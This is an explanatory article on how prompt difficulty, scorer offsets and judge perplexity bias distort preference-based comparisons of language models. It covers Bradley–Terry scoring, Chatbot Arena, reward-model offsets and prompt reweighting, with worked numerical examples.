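# Prompt difficulty and baseline-relative scoring in preference evaluations

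## How prompts can distort a comparison of models

Researchers use preference evaluations to compare language models by which of their answers are better. They choose a set of prompts (the questions or instructions given to a model), have each model answer them, and have a scorer judge the answers. They often call the models being compared policies, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever produces the behaviour. This distinguishes them from other language models that may serve as scorers in the same experiment. A scorer can be a person, a judge or a reward model. A judge is a general language model instructed to rate answers or choose between them. A reward model, usually trained on human preferences, takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number for quality.

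*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known evaluation with human scorers, a public website where visitors type any prompt, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site had collected around 240,000 votes by January 2024, nine months after it opened. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) examines AlpacaEval, which instead uses a fixed list of 805 instructions. Every model answers all of them, and a judge compares each answer with that of one fixed baseline model. The result is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the scorer prefers a model's answer to the other model's, with ties usually counting as half. AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities, which gives much the same result. A model compared with itself has a win rate of 50%.

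Win rates against different opponents are hard to compare, since 60% against a strong model may mean more than 80% against a weak one. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every competitor a strength s and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

The log-odds that A beats B equal the difference between their strengths. A has a 50% chance of winning if their strengths are equal, 73% if A's is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The method goes back to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952, and *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) lists chess and Go federations among its users. Adding 100 to every strength changes none of the probabilities, so Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero and measured the others relative to it.

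Arena, as the site now calls itself, publishes model strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's report on the leaderboard, lists the top three models at 1527, 1520 and 1513 points in the week to 22 November 2026, with only 2 points between seventh place and tenth. The 14-point lead of first place over third predicts winning about 52% of votes, and a 2-point lead predicts 50.3%. With margins this small, a modest distortion from the prompts is enough to reorder the list.

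### Four problems that share a name

Complaints that an evaluation "ignores difficulty" can refer to at least four different things. It helps to write the score of model m on prompt x as a sum:

score(m, x) = ability(m) + b(x) + d(m, x) + error

Here b(x) is the prompt effect, the part of the score that all answers to prompt x share, and d(m, x) is the model-by-prompt interaction, how much better or worse than usual model m does on prompt x. In these terms, the four problems are as follows.

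- Confounding: the models answered different prompts, so their averages contain different amounts of b(x).
- Noise: the models answered the same prompts, but the spread of b(x) from prompt to prompt makes each average look less certain than the comparison really is.
- Interaction: d(m, x) is large enough that the better model changes with the prompt.
- Offset: the scorer's numbers mean different things on different prompts, so that a 7 here is not a 7 there, and part of b(x) reflects the scale and has nothing to do with the quality of the answers.

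Collecting more prompts of the same kind reduces noise. It does nothing for the other three.

### Confounding

Suppose policy A is half a point better than policy B on both easy and hard prompts, but the two policies were given different tests.

| | Score on easy prompts | Score on hard prompts | Easy share of its test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 8 | 4 | 20% | 4.8 |
| Policy B | 7.5 | 3.5 | 80% | 6.7 |

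A's average is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8, and B's is 0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 3.5 = 6.7. B appears to lead by 1.9 points, although it scores 0.5 lower than A on both easy and hard prompts. Both policies score 4 points higher on easy prompts than on hard ones, and B's test had 60 percentage points more easy prompts, which raises its average by 2.4 relative to A's. Subtracting A's real lead of 0.5 leaves 1.9. Even 12.5 percentage points more easy prompts in B's test would have been enough to make the averages equal. If both policies were tested on the same mix of prompts, A would lead by 0.5 whatever the mix.

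Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) recounts that Blyth coined the name in 1972, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. The paradox is troublesome in practice because the result looks stable. If someone repeats the test with a hundred times as many prompts in the same proportions, the averages settle closer to 4.8 and 6.7, and the error bars narrow.

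Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated how much such gaps in coverage can distort a ranking. When every system was tested on every item, ranking by plain averages reproduced the true order. In a simulated comparison of security products, a third of the product–attack pairs were missing, the attacks differed widely in difficulty, and some products were tested mainly on easy ones. The rank correlation with the true order fell to 0.809. The true third-place product ranked first, and the true second-place product ranked fifth. Kang states that plain averages are safe if either every system is tested on every item or the gaps are random with respect to difficulty.

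In the same simulations, item response theory, a family of models that estimates difficulty and ability together, recovered the true order almost perfectly. This result deserves less weight because Kang generated the data from the same model that the method then fitted, so the method was almost certain to succeed. The failure of the averages does not depend on that choice, because it follows from the arithmetic above.

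Besides difficulty in the everyday sense, tests can differ in the wording of a question and the order of its parts. *Measured or Real?* (2026) warns that if some models never see a particular configuration of wording and order, this adds a bias that more questions cannot remove. To demonstrate this, the paper compares each model with itself. Eight of a model's 16 configurations supply one set of scores and the other eight supply the rival set, so any declared winner is false. A pooled comparison named a false winner in 18.7% of 9,600 such splits. The paper's own, more cautious procedure still did so in 3.6%, but the splits deliberately break the condition for that procedure's guarantee, which is that the configurations are fixed in advance and all of them are given to every model.

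### Noise

When every model answers the same prompts, b(x) adds the same amount to every model's average, so it cancels out of the differences between models and cannot affect their order. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) relies on this when it ranks 1,348 models on one set of 5,761 benchmark questions.

Even when two policies answer the same prompts, differences in prompt difficulty can affect how certain their ranking appears. Suppose policies A and B answer the same 100 prompts, half easy and half hard, and A scores half a point higher on every prompt, averaging 6 to B's 5.5. Each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 2, almost all of it due to the difference between easy and hard prompts, so each average has a standard error of 0.2. An analyst who treats the two averages as independent gets a standard error of about 0.28 for the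 difference, and the lead of 0.5 falls short of the usual threshold for significance. An analyst who subtracts B's score from A's on each prompt and averages the results finds no variation in the differences. In real data the differences do vary, but subtracting prompt by prompt still reduces the standard error whenever hard prompts lower both policies' scores.

A difficulty term can be useful even when there is no confounding to correct. Dubois and colleagues include one for each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. They note that the choice of model does not affect an instruction's difficulty, but that accounting for difficulty can still make the estimates more precise by explaining variation that would otherwise count as error. The effect of controlling for difficulty therefore depends on whether the models answered the same prompts. If they did, the correction may well narrow the error bars,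 but there was no unfair advantage from easier prompts to remove.

### Interaction

Arena's voters compare two answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that is equally hard for every model favors none of them. Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) show this formally in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, using a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each competitor's strength is a function of the prompt's features. Adding the same function to all the strengths changes no predicted vote, so a feature matters only if it affects some competitors' strengths differently from others'. They fitted the model to five chatbots of the GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 generation, using public Arena data and prompt length as the only feature. The estimated strengths crossed, so a chatbot that ranked higher on short prompts could rank lower on long ones. The uncertainty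 also grew with length, and beyond a certain point the data no longer supported an order among several of the chatbots. Some of the crossings may therefore be noise, and the ranking for long prompts is better read as partial.

Interaction differs from the other problems in that there may be no error to correct. If B beats D on 90% of prompts of one kind and on 20% of another, and the two never tie, then B wins overall when the first kind makes up more than about 43% of the test and loses when it makes up less. Both results are right, each for its own mix. The question "which model is better?" has no answer until someone says which prompts matter and how much. (A milder form is a lead that shrinks on some prompts without changing sign. Prompts differ in discrimination, that is, in how sharply they separate stronger from weaker models.)

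The 90% and 20% come from a simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical audit of Arena. The simulation shows how interaction can turn into confounding. Four hypothetical models are compared in two phases, each dominated by a different kind of task. When all four stay to the end, the Bradley–Terry ranking reflects the whole history. When model D is retired after the first phase, its record consists mostly of tasks on which B beats it by a wide margin. The final ranking then places A and D too low and B and C too high, even though every vote is a fair comparison of two answers to the same prompt.

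The simulation's win probabilities are invented, so it can't show how far Arena's real ranking has moved. But the kinds of changes it models did happen on Arena. The audit found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and that 205 models had almost stopped receiving votes without any announcement, compared with 47 that the site officially listed as retired.

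### Offset

Chiang and colleagues chose votes over grades partly because they doubted they could hold thousands of visitors to one grading standard. Judges and reward models do give grades, and their standard can shift too. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) had eight scorers grade pairs of answers in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. The content was the same in every language, but the judges' average grades differed between languages by 0.4 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Answers in Hindi and Hebrew scored high, while those in Italian and French scored low.

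The usual check on a scorer does not detect this problem. It measures within-prompt accuracy, which is how often the scorer puts two answers to the same prompt in the order that the reference labels give. One reward model's accuracy on safety prompts was high in both English (93%) and Ukrainian (87%). But with a single pass mark for all languages, 23% of the English answers passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. For a loaded question about free speech, the model correctly ranked the worse answer below the better one in both languages. However, it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so that answer failed in English and passed in Ukrainian.

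A few lines of algebra explain how a scorer can be so accurate and so inconsistent at once. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x, and let c(x) be any function of the prompt alone. Define a second scorer by r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two answers to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + c(x) − r(x, y₂) − c(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

The shift cancels, whatever c is. The two scorers rank the answers to each prompt identically, pick the same best answer and have the same within-prompt accuracy. For answers to two different prompts x and z, the difference becomes

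r′(x, y₁) − r′(z, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(z, y₂) + c(x) − c(z),

and the last two terms can reverse the order. If one answer has a 7 and an answer to another prompt has a 6, adding 2 to every score on the second prompt puts the 6 ahead at 8. A pass mark compares answers across prompts in just this way. So does anyone who picks the top 30% from a large pool of answers, or who averages the scores of policies that answered different prompts. In that last case the offset acts as a confounder even when the prompts are equally hard: two copies of one policy, one tested in English and the other in Ukrainian, would get different averages from the reward model above.

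The standard way of training reward models leaves c(x) open. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, stress that the Bradley–Terry model does two rather different jobs in this field. In a leaderboard the competitors are whole models, each with thousands of matches. In reward modelling the competitors are individual answers, most of which appear in a single comparison, and a neural network has to predict their strengths from the text. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable, by minimising

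−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Both answers in a pair normally belong to the same prompt, so the loss contains only the difference between their scores, and the prompt-dependent term c(x) cancels. No amount of such data can determine c(x). The trained network still outputs definite numbers, but their overall level for a given prompt is a by-product of how the network generalises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device".

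Reward models were built to train policies, and for that purpose it hardly matters if scores run higher on some prompts than on others. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train policies on preferences without a separate reward model, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. It shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and, under the usual training objective, the same best policy. A policy can't raise its score during training by switching to an easier prompt, only by giving a better answer to the prompt it has. Differences between prompts become a problem when someone reuses the scores to compare answers to different prompts.

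Regression on ratings does determine the offset. The model is trained on human grades, and the loss is the squared difference between its score and the grade. For the answers to one prompt, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) splits this loss into two parts: the errors in the spacing of the answers around their average, and the squared difference between the average score and the average grade. A shift c(x) changes only the second part. If human raters gave two answers a 2 and a 4, a model that scores them 2 and 4 has no regression loss, and one that scores them 7 and 9 has a loss of 25 per answer. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.127 for both models because both score the answers 2 points apart.

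Regression teaches the model the raters' own scoring level, so if the raters were lenient on some kinds of prompt, the model will learn their leniency. Comparisons between answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues propose as an alternative to the usual pairs, also carry information about the offset, since c(x) − c(z) stays in the loss. These comparisons are harder for the annotator, who has to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

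Subtracting each prompt's average score removes its offset, b(x), which includes real differences in how good the answers are as well as quirks of the scale. In experiments by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, this subtraction usually made selection across prompts worse.

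## Measuring difficulty, perplexity and base-rate quality

Researchers need a difficulty score for each prompt to check whether two policies faced equally hard tests, or whether one policy's lead grows on harder prompts. Some methods compute this score from the prompt's text alone, while others use models' answers to the prompt or people's votes on those answers. Scores from different methods agree only loosely.

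### Judging difficulty from the prompt

The cheapest way to measure prompt difficulty is to have a language model apply a written checklist to each prompt. Li, Chiang and Dunlap (2024) describe the seven criteria behind Chatbot Arena's "Hard Prompts" category: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, labelled over a million of the site's prompts. A prompt's hardness score is the number of criteria it meets. "Hello" scores 0, "what is cake" scores 1, and a request for a hydroponic nutrient recipe with precise amounts scores 6. The hard category consists of the roughly 20% of prompts that score 6 or 7, and some models rank differently in it than they do overall.

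The labelling model never sees an answer, so prompts can be scored without running the policies, and a policy's mistakes cannot affect the score. But the checklist only describes the kind of request and doesn't measure how well models handle it. One published example with a score of 6 is a request for the integral of e^(−x²) over the whole real line, a standard textbook result. The count also gives all seven criteria equal weight, although prompts that need creativity and prompts that need technical accuracy may be hard for very different models.

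A researcher can also ask a model to rate difficulty directly. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the models under study, to rate each task twice, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. The scale for the first rating runs from 1 (very hard) to 10 (very easy), so higher scores mean easier tasks.

Models' ratings of task difficulty can look more informative than they are. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 10 without solving it. The ratings covered the whole scale, with an average of 5.88 and a standard deviation of 2.12. The models recognised the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the other tasks were barely related to their success on them.

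Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, compared models' difficulty estimates with real candidates' results on questions from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for physicians and the PANCE for physician assistants. They measured agreement using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Single ratings from Claude Opus 5 reached 0.443 on the USMLE and 0.488 on the PANCE.

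Six smaller open-weight models usually did better when they only had to pick the harder of two questions. Each question appeared in at least 40 comparisons, with every pair shown in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model converted the outcomes into a difficulty scale. For the best of the six, the correlation rose from 0.349 to 0.424 on the USMLE and from 0.411 to 0.439 on the PANCE. Ten to fifteen comparisons per question gave most models about 95% of the full benefit. More comparisons did not help the weakest model, whose correlation stayed near 0.06 on the PANCE.

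Xiong and colleagues also had 13 models answer the exam questions. The probability a model assigned to the correct option predicted human difficulty better than whether the model answered correctly. Combining these signals with the pairwise comparisons and simple features such as question length gave correlations of 0.447 and 0.494 on held-out questions. The winning entry in a 2024 contest on the same USMLE questions achieved 0.25.

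A correlation of 0.45 to 0.49 accounts for only 20–25% of the variation in the ordering. That is enough to sort a large pool of prompts into rough difficulty bands, but too little to rely on the label for any single prompt. Everyday prompts may be easier to rate for difficulty than these exam questions, whose writers deliberately remove verbal clues to difficulty. They may also be harder to rate, since many have no correct answer.

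### Hard for people and hard for models

The medical exams measure difficulty for human candidates, but a preference evaluation usually needs a measure of difficulty for models. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes human difficulty, a model's expected success rate over many sampled answers, and the model's success under one fixed way of choosing an answer. A task with a 30% success rate is hard if the user takes the model's first answer, but fairly easy if they can check ten.

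Questions that people label as harder are not always harder for models. Human annotators labeled the difficulty of the questions in *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic grammar and related skills. Median model accuracy was 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Qwen3-8B-Base got 73.1% of the hard questions right but only 50.0% of the medium ones.

The agreement was better in *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested models on Dutch word puzzles and grouped them by how many of three human judgments were correct. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized open model, solved 17.8% of the puzzles that all three judgments missed and 46.8% of those that all three got right, and the two middle groups fell in between. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that the humans got wrong. Human difficulty can therefore predict difficulty fairly well for weak models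 but poorly for strong ones.

### Failure rates and the circularity problem

The most direct measure of difficulty for models is how often they fail. The researcher has a panel of models answer each prompt, several times if possible, and records the share of failures, or the average score if answers are not simply right or wrong. This takes far more resources than reading the prompt, and it needs a working scorer.

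*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for coding agents, pools six models' attempts at each task, 30 in total. Tasks with a pass rate of at least 66.7% count as easy, those below 33.3% as hard, and the rest as medium. These cut-offs are more precise than 30 attempts can support. If every attempt at a task had a one-in-three chance of success, the pooled pass rate would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so luck alone would decide whether the task counted as medium or hard.

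The benchmark compares the same six models that make up that panel. The labels are harmless as a description of how those models performed, but using them to argue that one of the six does especially well on hard tasks is circular.

As an extreme example, suppose policies A and B each have a 50% chance of giving a good answer to any prompt. A researcher labels as hard all the prompts on which A failed, then compares the two policies on those prompts using the same answers. A scores 0% and B about 50%, even though the prompts are no harder than the others, because the researcher selected the prompts on which A happened to fail.

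Fresh answers from A would fix this example, because A would then also score about 50%. They would not help if A's failures were systematic. If A is poor at poetry and B at arithmetic, A's failures are mostly on poetry prompts, and A will fail those prompts again. Adding B to the panel is not enough either. Pooled failure rates are highest where most panel members fail, so a policy that shares its weaknesses with many other members will look worse on "hard" prompts than an equally good policy with unusual weaknesses.

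The remedy is a held-out panel: models that take no part in the comparison supply the difficulty scores, and the policies under test have no influence on them. The panel should come from several developers, since a policy's close relatives may share its weaknesses and bring the circularity back in a milder form. It should also be strong enough to solve some of the prompts. A panel that fails everything cannot tell a demanding prompt from an impossible one. (Difficulties fitted with item response theory also depend on which models supply the data.)

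### What a draw means

In evaluations that collect votes, frequent draws on a prompt may also indicate that it is easy. Voters may declare a draw when two answers are equally good, which should happen often on prompts that any model can handle. The usual rating systems instead treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally strong, and move their ratings closer together.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, tested the two readings on 106,000 battles (votes between two models' answers) from Chatbot Arena, then called LMArena. They also used two smaller sets of votes about search tools and image-reading models. Draws made up 30–40% of each set. GPT-4.1 rated each prompt's difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5 in a sample of 3,000 LMArena battles.

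Draws were more common on the easiest prompts (risk ratio 1.37) and the most objective ones (1.35). If 35% of votes on other prompts were draws, about 48% of votes on the easiest prompts would be. The gap between the two models' ratings hardly affected the draw rate, though it should matter most if draws mean equal strength. Across all 106,000 battles, draws became slightly rarer only among the 10% of pairs with the largest rating gaps, where the risk ratios were 0.89 to 0.96.

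Tang and colleagues then went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. Skipping the updates after draws improved the predictions by 0.5–3.0% on average, depending on the rating system, even though they still had to predict draws. Skipping the same number of updates at random made no difference. These percentages are relative, so the absolute gain is small. With Bradley–Terry ratings on the search data, accuracy rose from 46.28% to 47.29%.

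These results are better evidence that draws do not show two models to be equally strong than that draws measure difficulty. Only prompts rated 0 for difficulty had a draw rate clearly different from the rest. A single language model produced the ratings, and errors in them would hide some of the relationship between difficulty and draws. There is also reason to expect a weak relationship, because two answers can be equally bad as well as equally good. The share of "both are bad" votes also changes over time. A high draw rate therefore shows that a prompt does not separate models, but not whether it is too easy or too hard. In an arena, most prompts come from one visitor and receive one vote, so draw rates can be estimated only for groups of prompts.

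### Perplexity of prompts and perplexity of answers

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. For an answer y with T tokens, given the prompt x,

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/T) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ),

where the sum runs over all T tokens. If the model gives each token that actually appears a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. If it gives each a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2. The number belongs to the text and the measuring model together, so the same answer can have low perplexity for one judge and high perplexity for another.

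Applying the same formula to the prompt alone gives prompt perplexity. All answers to a prompt share this value, so it can distort a same-prompt comparison only if unusual wording hurts one policy more than the other. A same-prompt comparison does not remove the effect of answer perplexity, because it differs between the two answers.

#### Prompt perplexity as a confounder

Research on prompt perplexity began with the different question of how to word a task so that a model does well on it. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) proposed that models do better with more predictable wordings, because low perplexity suggests that the training data contained similar text, and found that this generally held. *The language of prompting* (2023) then reported many exceptions, including among larger instruction-tuned models. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large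 Language Models* (2024) compared paraphrases of the same request and found no definite correlation between their perplexity and the performance of Llama-family models.

All three studies measure how one model's performance changes with the prompt's wording. None tests whether prompt perplexity changes which of two models a scorer prefers. A simple, direct test would be to give both policies the same prompts, subtract one score from the other on each prompt, and see whether the difference varies with prompt perplexity. No such test seems to have been published. The evidence for prompt perplexity as a confounder is therefore indirect and mixed, and researchers who want to adjust for it should first check that it predicts anything in their own data.

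#### Do judges prefer predictable answers?

The evidence on answer perplexity is much stronger. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) grouped pairs of answers from a Chatbot Arena dataset of 33,000 dialogues by their difference in perplexity, then compared how often each judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Four of the six older open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than the humans did, as did the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models they added later. For most judges, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges may prefer their own answers mainly because those answers are predictable to them.

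*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) extended this to models from the judge's own family. Judges from four model families compared answers by other models from those four families. Candidates received 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from the other judges. Answers from a judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for other answers, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Controlling for this difference reduced the family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 on the log-odds scale.

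Part of that family effect might have reflected real differences in quality, and the first controls for quality had the same circularity problem because they came from the same panel of judges. Awuni and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on pairs for which two human annotators had agreed on a verdict. Adding the human verdicts barely changed the family effect, from 0.370 to 0.382. They stress that the 61% is still not a causal share, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and better.

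Perplexity also only partly predicts a judge's preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity, so perplexity alone would explain roughly 9–16% of the variation in preferences. Each pair in their data consisted of a correct and an incorrect answer to a multiple-choice question, one in English and the other in another language. The language of an answer affected the judge's choice even at equal perplexity, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. The correlation could be stronger or weaker for two long answers in the same language.

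A correct answer can have high perplexity just because the judge would have phrased it differently. To control for this, that study first let the judge answer the question in its own words, then used GPT-4.1 to put each candidate answer into that phrasing, and computed perplexity over the essential words only. Without these steps, perplexity partly measures style. That may be the aim in a study of bias, since style is one thing a judge might wrongly reward.

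Similar patterns appear in other kinds of scoring. In *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025), three models that checked maths solutions were more likely to call a solution wrong if its perplexity was high. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour answers from the language model they were built on. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five reward models systematically scored answers higher or lower depending on how closely they resembled the style of particular models. A simple correction to the reward models' internal activations reduced their length bias but did not work well for this style bias.

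Researchers should not necessarily subtract the effect of perplexity from every score, because people also seem to like predictable text a little. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by language models. Perplexity correlated weakly and negatively with almost all of the human ratings, most strongly with effectiveness (−0.23). It also correlated negatively with a judge's ratings on all 11 scales, including surprise and originality. Garbled or rambling answers have high perplexity too, and a correction that removes everything associated with perplexity would also remove the penalty a judge rightly gives them.

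A safer course is to record each answer's perplexity under the judge and to use a judge unrelated to the policies. If one policy's answers are much more predictable to the judge than the other's, a sample of human verdicts can show whether the judge favors the more predictable answers more than people do.

### Base-rate quality

Difficulty scores usually assume that an answer succeeds or fails. For open-ended prompts, such as a request for advice or a story, it is more natural to ask how good answers usually are. Base-rate quality is the average quality of the answers that a reference set of models gives to a prompt. With M reference models and K answers from each, the estimate is

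q(x) = (1 / MK) × Σ r(x, y),

where r is the scorer and the sum covers all MK answers. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. If scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the average of 12 answers has a standard error of 0.29, and the average of 32 has one of 0.18. More answers from the same models do not make q(x) any less dependent on the choice of models.

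The average should exclude the answers under test, for the same reason as with difficulty. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski sampled 12 reference answers per prompt from two small models, separately from the answers being assessed, so that no answer contributed to its own baseline.

Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, estimated the average reward for each of five models from 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts. They then predicted it from the prompt alone, using a linear model on an embedding (a list of numbers representing a text's content). With one of their reward models, the predictions explained 46–59% of the variation between prompts. Within a single category they explained less, for example 19–34% for maths. A researcher with a large pool of prompts could therefore sample answers for some of them and predict rough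 averages for the rest.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that this success is surprising because Bradley–Terry training does not determine the overall level of a reward model's scores on each prompt. Even when the average score is predictable, it may not reflect the quality of the answers. If a reward model gives low scores to all answers to legal questions, a linear model can learn to predict those scores just as easily whether or not the answers are poor.

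Comparison with human ratings suggests that these averages contain some of each. For the reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, a prompt's average score correlated at 0.40 to 0.58 with its average human rating. That range overstates the agreement, because the models and the humans had rated the same few answers. When the two averages came from different answers to the same prompt, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.31. Human ratings of one half of the answers correlated at only 0.38 with human ratings of the other half, so the reward models did worse than people, but not drastically worse.

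In a second comparison, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split a set of single-turn prompts at the median length. All 17 reward models gave lower average scores to answers on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings of the two halves hardly differed. This suggests that reward models are biased against answers to long prompts, and an analyst who relied on their scores alone would conclude that models handle long prompts badly.

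Even a perfect estimate of base-rate quality does not show whether a prompt is useful for comparing models. The following scores, out of ten, are invented.

| Prompt | Policy A | Policy B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an attachment that is missing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Prove a difficult theorem | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Convert miles to kilometres | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The first two prompts have the same poor average, but only the second separates the policies. Answers can be uniformly poor because the request is impossible, it lacks necessary information, every current model has the same weakness, or the scorer rejects good answers. The prompt doesn't help rank the policies in any of these cases.

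Prompts that every answer passes or every answer fails are common. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of 100 commonsense questions, all eight models failed the same 3 questions and passed the same 10 in every run. IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, has 541 prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski collected six answers to each prompt from two small models. All six passed on 218 prompts and all six failed on 54, so about half of the prompts did not distinguish between the answers.

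When prompts are scored pass or fail, two models' average pass rate on a prompt limits the gap between them. If the average is p, the gap is at most 2p or 2(1 − p), whichever is smaller. At an average of 5%, the gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points. At 50%, it can be anywhere from 0 to 100 points, since both models might pass half the time, or one might always pass and the other never. Prompts of medium difficulty therefore allow a large gap between models, but some will not produce one.

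To find out which prompts separate two models, a researcher has to estimate the gap between the models' average scores on each prompt, which takes more answers than estimating the average score. If the scores of a single model's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and two identical models each give four answers, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of about 0.7. A search for the most discriminating prompts with so few answers will mostly find prompts where one model scored higher by chance.

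## Choosing prompts and testing whether the ranking depends on them

A ranking of models applies to some population of prompts, such as everything visitors type into a public website or the questions one company's customers ask. A different population may produce a different ranking. Researchers can state which population their conclusion is about, then sample prompts from it or reweight the prompts they have to match it. To test whether the ranking depends on the choice of prompts, they can recompute it within each category of prompt and with each category left out, then report which models keep their order throughout.

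### Matching the prompts to a population

The simplest way to match a population is to draw prompts from it at random. A researcher who has only an existing test can reweight its categories instead. If π(k) is the share of category k in the target population, and s(m, k) is model m's average score on the test's prompts in that category, the reweighted score is

S(m) = Σ π(k) × s(m, k),

where the sum runs over all categories. Statisticians call this post-stratification. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) uses it to repair a test that had lost some of its prompts. The study rewrote benchmark questions in different people's writing styles and kept only the rewrites that preserved the meaning, which could leave too many easy questions. It therefore sorted the original questions into ten difficulty groups, averaged each model's scores within each group, and weighted the groups by their share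 of the original set. The difficulty groups came from the tested models' own scores, but the circularity is harmless here because the groups only restored the original mix.

Reweighting makes the result less precise. Suppose 30% of a test's 1,000 prompts are about software, but 90% of prompts in the target population are. Each software prompt then gets a weight of 3, and every other prompt gets a weight of 1/7. If scores vary equally in both groups, the weighted average is only as precise as a plain average over about 370 prompts.

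Reweighting the prompts in a test cannot make up for the kinds of prompts it lacks. For example, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena did not accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters, so its votes cannot show which model handles a long contract best.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count a repeated prompt every time it appears. In 2024, Li and colleagues limited the thousand or so most common prompts on Arena, mostly greetings, to 25 occurrences each, which removed 8.6% of the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about 197,000 conversations from November 2024 to April 2025 and found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates would cut an average of 20% of the prompts. Repeats belong in the sample if the conclusion is about what visitors type, but they give a few questions too much influence if it is about how well models handle varied requests. Repeats also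 make a test easier to prepare for, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### Recomputing the ranking by category

This invented example shows what each calculation adds. Policies A and B answer the same prompts, and a scorer picks the better answer to each.

| Category | Share of prompts | A's win rate against B | A's win rate with this category left out |
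|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 30% | 62% | 46.6% |
| Writing | 30% | 46% | 53.4% |
| Everyday questions | 40% | 47% | 54.0% |
| All prompts | 100% | 51.2% | |

A wins overall, but only because of the software prompts. If writing and everyday questions keep their relative sizes, A wins only if software makes up at least 22% of the test. When a researcher reports only the overall figure of 51.2%, readers can't tell whether it applies to them.

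If A had beaten B in all three categories, no reweighting of those categories could have put B ahead, because the overall difference would be a weighted average of three differences that all favor A. An ordering that holds in every category is therefore the strongest result this procedure can give, and one that passes only the leave-one-out test is weaker. With 20 equally sized categories, leaving one out removes only 5% of the prompts, so a model could lose in several categories and still come out ahead every time.

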